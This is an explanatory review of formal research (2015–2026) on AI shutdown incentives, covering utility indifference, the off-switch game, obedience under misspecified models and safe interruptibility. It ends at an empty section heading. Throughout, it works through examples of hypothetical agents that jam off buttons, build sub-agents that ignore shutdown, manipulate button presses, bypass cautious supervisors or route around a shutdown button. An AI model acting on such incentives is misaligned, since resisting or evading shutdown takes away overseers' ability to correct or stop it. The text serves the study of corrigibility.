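# Formal research on AI shutdown incentives between 2018 and 2022

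## The shutdown problem as it stood in 2016

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when its overseers tell it to, does not prevent or cause that instruction, and is otherwise useful. Four researchers stated the problem formally in a 2015 paper, tried some solutions, and showed that none fully worked. Over the next seven years, a few people continued the mathematical work using games, learning theory, causal diagrams and theorems about optimal behaviour.

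Simple machines hardly pose a shutdown problem. An engineer can put an emergency switch on a self-driving car and make sure that nothing the car controls can reach it. The problem arises with an agent that can disable the switch, talk people out of using it, or build a second machine without one. Whether such an agent would do these things depends on its objective, which is usually written as a stream of rewards.

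### Rewards, policies and the off switch

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a numerical reward that the agent receives at each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards), describes a robot that collects empty cans. Its states are high and low battery charge, and its actions are searching, waiting and recharging. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 when the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

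A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards each can expect, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, to take the numbers in Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. Discounting keeps the total finite when the process never ends. It can also stand for a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. The value of a policy π in a state *s* is the expected discounted total from there on, which equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

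$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V_\pi(s')$$

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state.

This model represents shutdown as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward. Take a cleaning robot with γ = 0.9. Each step of cleaning gives a reward of 1, followed by a 0.2 chance that the owner presses the off button and shuts the robot down. The robot can instead spend one step, with no reward, jamming the button, after which it can clean forever. If it always cleans, its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, which gives about 3.6. Uninterrupted cleaning is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so jamming first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is therefore to jam the button, even though the reward function has no term for the button or for survival.

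The result depends on the discount factor and the rewards. When γ is below about 0.69, the one step without reward outweighs the longer future, and the optimal policy leaves the button alone. If each step of cleaning gives a reward of −1 instead of +1, the off state is the best state, and a robot able to press its own button would do so at once. So an agent of this kind can have a reason to avoid shutdown or to seek it, and it would have neither only by luck.

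The argument is older than its MDP version. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, among other tendencies, "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave the example of a chess robot in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by the robot's own measure, and its best plan includes preventing shutdown.

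Omohundro argued for this conclusion but did not prove it as a theorem. He relied on a result from economics, that an agent is open to exploitation if its choices cannot be described as maximising some expected utility, and inferred that self-improving systems would turn themselves into maximisers. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his reasoning, identified a key assumption, that AIs will recast their goals as a utility function (a score for each possible outcome). Doubts about this assumption matter less for the formal work on shutdown, because nearly all of that work assumes a maximiser and derives the consequences.

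### The five conditions of 2015

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned the argument into a design problem. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, and the fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 as opening "a new problem area" (*New paper*, 2014), and its authors took it to a workshop in Austin the following January.

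Their definition of corrigibility is broad. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The researchers presented these requirements as a minimum ("including at least") and did not try to formalise them.

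What they did formalise is narrower and concerns one button. An incentive, here and in the later work, means what the best pursuit of the agent's objective would have it do, whatever its designers intended. A sub-agent is another agent or machine that the agent builds or directs. With those words the five conditions on the agent's utility function are:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
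2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in any other way.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Later papers often use "corrigible" as shorthand for meeting these five conditions, but Soares and colleagues presented them only as necessary conditions and were unsure what corrigible behaviour entails. The list omits deception that doesn't affect the shutdown button, and the repair of broken safety measures.

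### Utility indifference in numbers

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. There are two utility functions, a normal one that is probably flawed and a shutdown one that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use the normal one if the programmers do not press the button and the shutdown one if they do.

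Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from running normally and 0 from being shut down, and the shutdown button has a one-half chance of being pressed. The agent expects 5. If it can prevent the press by giving up 1, it expects 9, so it does. The designers might add a bonus *c* for shutting down. Doing nothing is then worth 5 + *c*/2, and the agent still blocks the button if *c* is below 8. If it can guarantee a press by giving up 1, it gets *c* − 1, which is better than doing nothing if *c* is above 12. Two of the paper's theorems prove in general that the agent will accept some loss to prevent the press if the bonus is too low, and some loss to cause it if the bonus is too high. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone if *c* is between 8 and 12, but this range exists only because manipulating the button reduces the agent's utility. As that loss shrinks, the range narrows to 10.

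In its simplest form, utility indifference gives an agent a compensating reward for shutting down, so that it expects the same total whether or not it shuts down. If the agent gets 10 for continuing to run and 0 for stopping, the compensating reward is exactly 10. The agent's expected reward then doesn't depend on the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, so it has no reason to give up even a small reward to change that probability.

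Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI's natural response is to seize the detonator first, so he proposed adjusting its utility function to value being blown up and not being blown up equally. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, rejected the alternative of giving the AI a false belief that nobody will ever push the button, because planting errors in a powerful reasoner has unpredictable effects. Indifference changes the agent's values and leaves its beliefs accurate, though the agent then behaves as if shutdown were impossible.

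A fixed payment of 10 soon goes wrong. If the agent wins a lottery and normal running becomes worth 1,000, it has every reason to protect itself again. Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment depend on the agent's first action *a*:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

Here $U_N$ is the normal utility, $U_S$ is the shutdown utility, and the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$ after a press. The term $f(a)$ is the utility the agent would have expected from continuing to run, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. In the example, f = 10 − 0 = 10. They proved that an agent with this utility function shuts down after a press, and that before a press it acts exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and believes no press will come.

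### Where the 2015 design failed

That second property looks like success, and both of the failures that Soares and colleagues found come from it.

One problem concerns sub-agents. Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Software that stops the machines when the shutdown button is pressed takes slightly more effort to write, so normal running is worth 10 with it and 10.1 without it. Without it, the machines keep moving after a shutdown, which the shutdown utility scores at −1,000. When the button is pressed, the agent receives a payment equal to its normal utility minus its shutdown utility, which cancels the penalty. A press therefore yields 0 + 10 = 10 with the obedient software and −1,000 + (10.1 + 1,000) = 10.1 with the disobedient software. The agent leaves the machines uncontrollable to gain 0.1, and the paper's sixth theorem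 shows that the same holds however small the saving and however terrible the shutdown. The worse the agent makes its own shutdown, the larger its payment. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong reference article that shares its title with Armstrong's report, concludes that one should "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The agent is also indifferent to the button itself. Armstrong acknowledged that his agent has no motive to protect the off-switch mechanism and may dismantle it if it needs the raw materials, so he wanted other safeguards alongside indifference. The two 2015 papers differ somewhat on the extent of the problem. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version avoids the failure with the shutdown machinery but makes the agent take bad gambles, whereas Armstrong listed disobedient sub-agents among the open issues with his approach and thought a small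 tweak might resolve them.

The other failure is what Soares and colleagues called managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose that a coin toss decides the normal utility, with heads worth 10 and tails 0. An agent that does nothing expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads. "What running on would have been worth" is then 10, so the agent receives 10 in compensation after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown half the time, violating condition 3, without changing the coin's odds. By the same reasoning, it would remove an existing arm that pressed the button on heads, violating condition 2. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive after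 every disappointing outcome, so that people press it.

The theorems cover only one way of combining two utility functions, so they do not prove that the five conditions are incompatible. Soares and colleagues conjectured only that "it seems possible" that no other simple combination would work. They thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix the news-managing. They found the sub-agent failure harder, because condition 4 requires the agent to spend effort on staying stoppable while condition 5 requires it to behave like a normal maximiser, and they did not know how much effort was right. They also did not know how to specify shutdown itself for an agent halfway through putting up a building, where stopping the cranes at once might endanger people nearby. They considered giving up utility maximisation altogether but had no replacement.

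### Who took it up

In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (May 2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter sorted the proposed solutions into three approaches: making the agent indifferent to shutdown, making it behave as if shutdown will not happen, or making it uncertain about its own reward function, so that it treats a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that stopping is better. They noted that Armstrong had shown the first two to be equivalent in a certain sense. They listed sub-agents among the problems that had received comparatively little attention.

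Few groups worked on shutdown incentives. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, worked with Armstrong on learning algorithms that interruptions do not distort. Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University analysed shutdown and self-modification in theoretically ideal agents. One of its members, Tom Everitt, moved to DeepMind and, with colleagues there and at Oxford, developed causal diagrams that show an agent's incentives, along with designs that remove the incentive to tamper with the reward. Alexander Turner at Oregon State University led the work on theorems about optimal policies and power. Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, returned to the five conditions in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which restated them in a Markov decision process and presented a corrected form of indifference that met all five.

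Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, chose to make the agent uncertain about its objective, an idea that Soares and colleagues had already considered and set aside. Soares and colleagues gave the counterexample of an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. They argued that this agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

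## The off-switch game when people err or the robot's model is wrong, from 2016

The Berkeley group proposed giving the robot no objective of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises those probabilities as it watches what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. If a robot used that technique alone to learn that a person likes coffee, it might try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, the robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, so it brings her the coffee.

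The game is a Markov decision process with a set of actions for each player and a parameter θ, visible only to the person, that fixes the reward function. Because both players receive the same reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she first makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she puts a weight of 0.49 on paperclips and 0.51 on staples. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is acting alone would conclude from this that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and a robot that expects to be taught makes 50 of each, worth 50.

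Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies depends on the past only through the robot's current belief about θ. Solving such games still took a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally.

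### Why an uncertain robot waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to a single decision about shutdown. The robot has one action in mind, whose value to the person is U. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the switch. This yields U.
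- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields U, or presses the off switch, which yields 0.

Write π(U) for the chance that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], and the best the robot can do without her is the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

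Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected value of acting is 6 − 4 = 2. A person who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value of deferring to her is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive to defer is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, which equals the expected loss she prevents, 0.4 × 10.

The result does not depend on these numbers. A rational person switches the robot off when U is negative, which yields 0, and lets it act when U is positive, so waiting is never worth less than acting or switching off. Waiting is worth strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is the general result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Waiting helps only because the person's choice depends on U. If lightning rather than a person hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth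 1, and the robot would do better to act. Utility indifference at best leaves a robot with no preference about its switch, whereas this robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e, while acting is still worth 2. The robot stops deferring when e exceeds 0.4. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot inclined to act defers only while the person's error rate is below the robot's own probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 90% sure the action is good defers up to an error rate of 0.1, and one that is 99% sure defers up to 0.01. A robot that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would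 be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch".

Real people err more often when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the slope of π, meaning how much more readily she allows a better action. The first term is the benefit of her tending to overrule the robot when it is wrong, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss her overruling would cause if it were random.

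In simulations of a robot serving a population of customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

In the game, the robot can also learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide. In the example, this plan is worth 6 and waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot would prefer the plan to consulting anyone who ever errs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of any other source as a third condition on the result, alongside a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose decisions track her interests.

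### Different kinds of human error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that an irrational person does not fit game theory, which assumes rational players, and that normally distributed beliefs are often unrealistic. They addressed the first problem by treating the person as a rational player with a random utility function. Someone who chooses wrongly with probability 1 − p behaves exactly like a rational player whose utility function is u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. The game can therefore start with a random draw of her utility function, after which she plays rationally.

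What happens next depends only on the sign of U and whether she decides correctly. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that U is positive and negative, counting zero as positive. In those two cases, let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average values of U, and r⁺ and r⁻ the probabilities that she decides correctly.

| Case | Probability | Acting yields | Waiting yields | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U positive, she allows it | p⁺r⁺ | m⁺ | m⁺ | 0 |
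| U positive, she stops it | p⁺(1 − r⁺) | m⁺ | 0 | m⁺ |
| U negative, she stops it | p⁻r⁻ | m⁻ | 0 | m⁻ |
| U negative, she allows it | p⁻(1 − r⁻) | m⁻ | m⁻ | 0 |

Acting beats waiting when the probability-weighted gains add up to more than zero:

$$p^+(1-r^+)\,m^+ + p^-r^-m^- > 0$$

The first term is the value lost through her needless stops. The second is negative because m⁻ is negative, and its size is the loss prevented by her justified stops. In the running example, the left side is 6e − 4(1 − e) = 10e − 4, which is positive when e exceeds 0.4, as before.

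This version works for any belief about U, and it separates two kinds of mistake. Suppose the person in the example stops good actions with probability x and allows bad ones with probability y. The robot then bypasses her when 6x + 4y exceeds 4. If she approves everything, x = 0 and y = 1, so waiting is worth exactly as much as acting. If she stops every bad action but also more than two thirds of the good ones, the robot bypasses her. In this game, the robot may therefore bypass an overcautious supervisor but not a careless one.

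### When disobedience pays

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a long series of orders instead of a single decision. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot follows the order or does something else. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders. The researchers measured the robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it expects from its own choice compared with following the order.

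With a correct model, this advantage is never negative for the optimal robot, which obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. A robot that always obeys can never do better than its owner's judgement, but as orders accumulate, the optimal robot's estimate approaches the true weights, and it eventually follows an order only when that order is the best choice. The less rational the person, the larger the eventual advantage, although the optimal robot takes longer to reach it because the person's orders are noisier evidence.

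The results change under model misspecification, meaning an error in the robot's assumptions. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions and ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could turn negative, leaving the person worse off than with a blindly obedient machine. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more, and it still reached the full advantage in the long run.

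One of their examples shows how a limited model can make a robot always disobey a particular order. The robot scores actions on two features, and the three available actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best, because any weights that favour it over one of the others favour the remaining one even more. The robot therefore never follows an order to take the middle action, not even the first such order. If the middle action were shutting down, the off switch would never work.

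Milli and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a robot's model is missing something. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate (the weights that make the orders so far most probable) should follow nearly every first order it receives, provided its model can explain those orders. The robot therefore obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and counts how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing that order alone. If it would have done so for far fewer than all of the orders, its model probably lacks something and it should go on obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the check, and it did just as well when the model was complete. The maximum likelihood robot also acts the same way whether or not it correctly judges how noisy the person's orders are, unlike the theoretically optimal robot. Milli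 and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### Carey's faulty robots

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, looked at errors in the code that defines the robot's reward function. In his example, the person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The person knows θ and gives orders, and the robot infers θ from them. The reward function is correct in 90% of robots, but in the other 10% a programmer's sign error makes the robot compute the risky path as worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot has the right probabilities for θ and does not know that its reward function could be wrong.

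The faulty robot calculates that it gets 2 or 54 from the risky path, depending on θ, and 1 from the safe path. It therefore takes the risky path whatever it believes about θ, and no order can change its choice. In half of the games with a faulty robot, θ is 1 and the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of all games, so it contributes −2.5 to her expected total. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, that total is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever orders she gives.

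Carey then added a shutdown button partway along the risky path, but the average loss stayed at 2.5. The faulty robot estimates that continuing is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0, so it ignores the shutdown instruction.

A hard-coded rule does help. Suppose the robot must shut down when told to and chooses freely otherwise. The person can order it to take the safe path, then order it to shut down if it reaches the button. The working robots take the safe path, which has a value of 1. The faulty ones start on the risky path and shut down at the button, which has a value of 0. The person's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

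Finally, Carey gave the robot a route that reaches the same outcome without passing the button. The faulty robot knows that it must shut down if ordered and that people sometimes give wrong orders, so its only sure way to avoid shutdown is to stay away from the button. It takes the detour, and the expected value is negative again because the shutdown rule, which still works perfectly, is never applied.

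Carey tried two fixes to the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes all the robots shut down, including the working ones, so the game is worth nothing. The second fix is a compensating reward equal to what the robot expects once it reaches the button, a simple form of utility indifference. This restores the 0.9 if the detour leaves the robot worse off. If the detour benefits the robot, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, the large loss returns.

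The check that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail. A robot's software might treat a better action and a worse one as the same action, and always carry out the worse one. If the person keeps ordering the better action during the initial period, the robot's model predicts her orders perfectly, so the robot passes the check and then does the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores every shutdown order after that.

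### Whether ignoring an order is a fault

The Berkeley researchers considered some disobedience desirable. Milli and colleagues gave the example of a car that should yield to an owner who takes the wheel because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The toddler's car in the off-switch game is a similar example. On this view, a robot does what a person would want if it defers to her only when that helps her.

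Carey replied that a shutdown button is meant to stop the machine when every other assurance has failed, including when it is ignoring its operators. The off-switch theorems apply when the prior and the reward function are free of errors, and a designer who could guarantee that would have much less need of a button. He wanted a small module, with code simple enough to verify, to override the robot's actions, and he wanted the robot to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module even when the rest of its design is wrong. He thought this was feasible within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning but did not show how to do it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related objection, that the off-switch result presupposes an agent already trying to optimise a human's utility function, which is itself a difficult open problem.

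In the running example, a robot that wrongly believes U is certainly +10 calculates that waiting is worth 10(1 − e) and acting is worth 10. It therefore acts without giving a person who errs once in a thousand decisions the chance to switch it off, even though the action is still bad in four cases out of ten. Honest learning also lowers the error rate the robot accepts, from 0.4 to 0.01 as its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.99, and nothing in its calculation distinguishes earned confidence from confidence caused by a bug. So the Berkeley argument holds for everyday corrections of a robot that basically works, and Carey's holds for a button of last resort. Milli and colleagues came close to granting this when they recommended erring towards obedience.

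*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires only in specified circumstances that an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. It drops the condition that the agent must not try to cause a request, because encouraging shutdown need not be undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Limiting the requirement to certain circumstances handles the toddler case, but someone has to specify those circumstances, and a faulty robot may misjudge whether they hold.

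### Private information

Everyone in these games assumes that the person knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption but kept the person perfectly rational and the goal fully shared. In their main example a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version (legacy) or the new one (modern), again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

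| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average over all four cases is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any request is about modern code, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant acts without permission half the time, even though she never makes mistakes and they have the same goals.

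An assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing the person doesn't, which generalises the 2016 result, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. In between, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. When she sees the whole number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Knowing the whole number lets her approve exactly the right uses of the first type, but only if she can tell from the request which type it is. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send more messages, can also make it defer less.

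Garber and colleagues argued that people could object to behaviour that maximises the person's payoff because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Designers should therefore know when maximising it leads an assistant to bypass her. They left open whether their examples are typical of real situations. The word "shutdown" is also used broadly here. The file-deleting assistant runs code without asking, but it does not resist anyone who tries to stop it. The original game also treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as the same option.

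*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of utility functions meant to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted form of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) sets up a separate game about when to use limited human oversight, and this game does not rely on the robot's uncertainty about preferences. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) shows that the original off-switch game is a special case of games with several agents.

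### Learning from choices, and from choices people cannot make

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered the human error in Wängberg and colleagues' model artificial, because few people make mistakes by minimising their own utility. They also noted that the robot in that model never learns about the human's preferences. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message consisting of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. She errs because she can't tell apart options of similar value, so her choices between them are partly random.

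The main results still hold. A robot never has a reason to bypass a rational person, and it defers to an erring one only if it is uncertain about her utility. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices, robots using any of three methods for tracking uncertainty sometimes deferred, while one that kept only its single best estimate never did. Benavoli and colleagues concluded that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their own uncertainty. They equated not deferring with disabling the off switch, so the simulation is relevant to resistance to shutdown only if that interpretation is right.

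They also consider communication that lowers the payoff. If asking lowers it at all, a robot without uncertainty never asks, even when the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result requires human feedback that doesn't lower the payoff. In the running example, a robot that is 60% sure of the action consults a perfect person as long as asking lowers the payoff by less than 4. A robot that is 99% sure asks only if the reduction is less than 0.1.

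Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, considered options that a person cannot rank because they are better in different ways. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people pick one of two answers. A person with no overall preference may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time, and a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will take this for error. If this happens in 30% of her decisions and she tosses a coin each time, the robot will estimate that she errs 15% of the time. It will still defer to her if it is 60% sure of its action, but not if it is 90% sure, even though she has made no mistake. The paper proposes letting people answer that they cannot choose, and giving the robot a model with several utility functions.

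For shutdown, they propose giving the instruction lexical priority over the task, which means that no gain on the task, however large, can make up for evading shutdown. With ordinary utility numbers, enough small gains always add up to more than any one large loss, so they use utilities with separate levels. The robot must also learn that whether the person wants it to shut down depends on what she has just told it, which they say is hard to learn from preference data. Because the instruction ranks first, the robot would obey even if it were certain that she was wrong. That is closer to the hard-coded rule in Carey's games than to the deference of 2016, which came from the robot's doubt about what she wanted.

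## Safe interruptibility with many agents and modified actions, 2016–2021

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about what a person wants, but most reinforcement learning agents just try actions, receive rewards and adjust. If an operator keeps stopping such an agent before it reaches a reward, it may learn to avoid the operator or disable the button. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility*, last edited in 2017, describes this as a subproblem of corrigibility from a machine learning perspective, where an agent that people interrupt must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

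*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and the owner shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. The reward function is correct, but the owner's interventions have distorted the task.

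### When interruptions leave learning unchanged

Orseau and Armstrong proposed to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Their model has a trigger, such as a signal from a remote control, an interruption policy that the agent then follows, such as stepping back from a cliff, and a probability θ that the agent obeys the trigger. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, it ends up behaving as well as it could in the task without interruptions. In symbols:

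$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step t, including interruptions, π is the policy the agent has learned to follow when nobody interrupts it, and π* is the optimal policy. Both values are calculated as if no further interruptions will occur. So the agent may be interrupted any number of times, but in the long run it must act as if each interruption were the last.

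The probability θ that the agent obeys an interruption has to start below 1 because an agent that always obeys may never learn what happens past the point where people stop it. It must then approach 1 over time. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the agent obeys with probability 1 − 1/log t at step t, which is about 93% after a million steps. Ignoring the other 7% of interruptions is a high failure rate for a stop button, though the schedule has to cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every opportunity.

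Whether a learning algorithm has the property depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table Q(s, a) with an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the entry for that step towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
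- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses a process with two states. In a slightly simplified version, the states are a corridor and a workshop. In the corridor, a robot can tidy up for a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or enter the workshop for a reward of 1. In the workshop, it earns 1 for working and 0 for standing still, and either way it returns to the corridor at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5, entering and working forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and tidying forever is worth 1.8. A supervisor then makes the robot stand still in the workshop with probability θ.

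Under Q-learning, the value of entering is 1 plus half the value of the best workshop action. That action is working, which is worth 2, so entering is also worth 2, however often the supervisor steps in. Tidying once and then returning to the best plan is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the robot keeps entering. The forced steps change only the learned value of standing still, which settles at its correct value of 1.

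Sarsa learns the value of what actually happens. If the robot always enters, being in the corridor is worth 2 − 2θ/3. This falls below 1.8 once θ exceeds 0.3, and since θ rises towards 1, the robot learns to stay in the corridor, where the supervisor never stops it. Orseau and Armstrong corrected this with a small change to Sarsa, which computes its target using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed. They proved that both Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa are safely interruptible in any finite MDP where every state is reachable from every other, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

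"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) left open whether methods that search directly over policies can be made safely interruptible. It also set aside interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. Indifference is the wrong aim for these, because the agent ought to prepare so that stopping does little damage to its work.

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps earning reward while people control the real machine. They did so because an agent loses reward if pressing the button ends a trial early, even if the designers switch off learning at that moment.

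### Several learners

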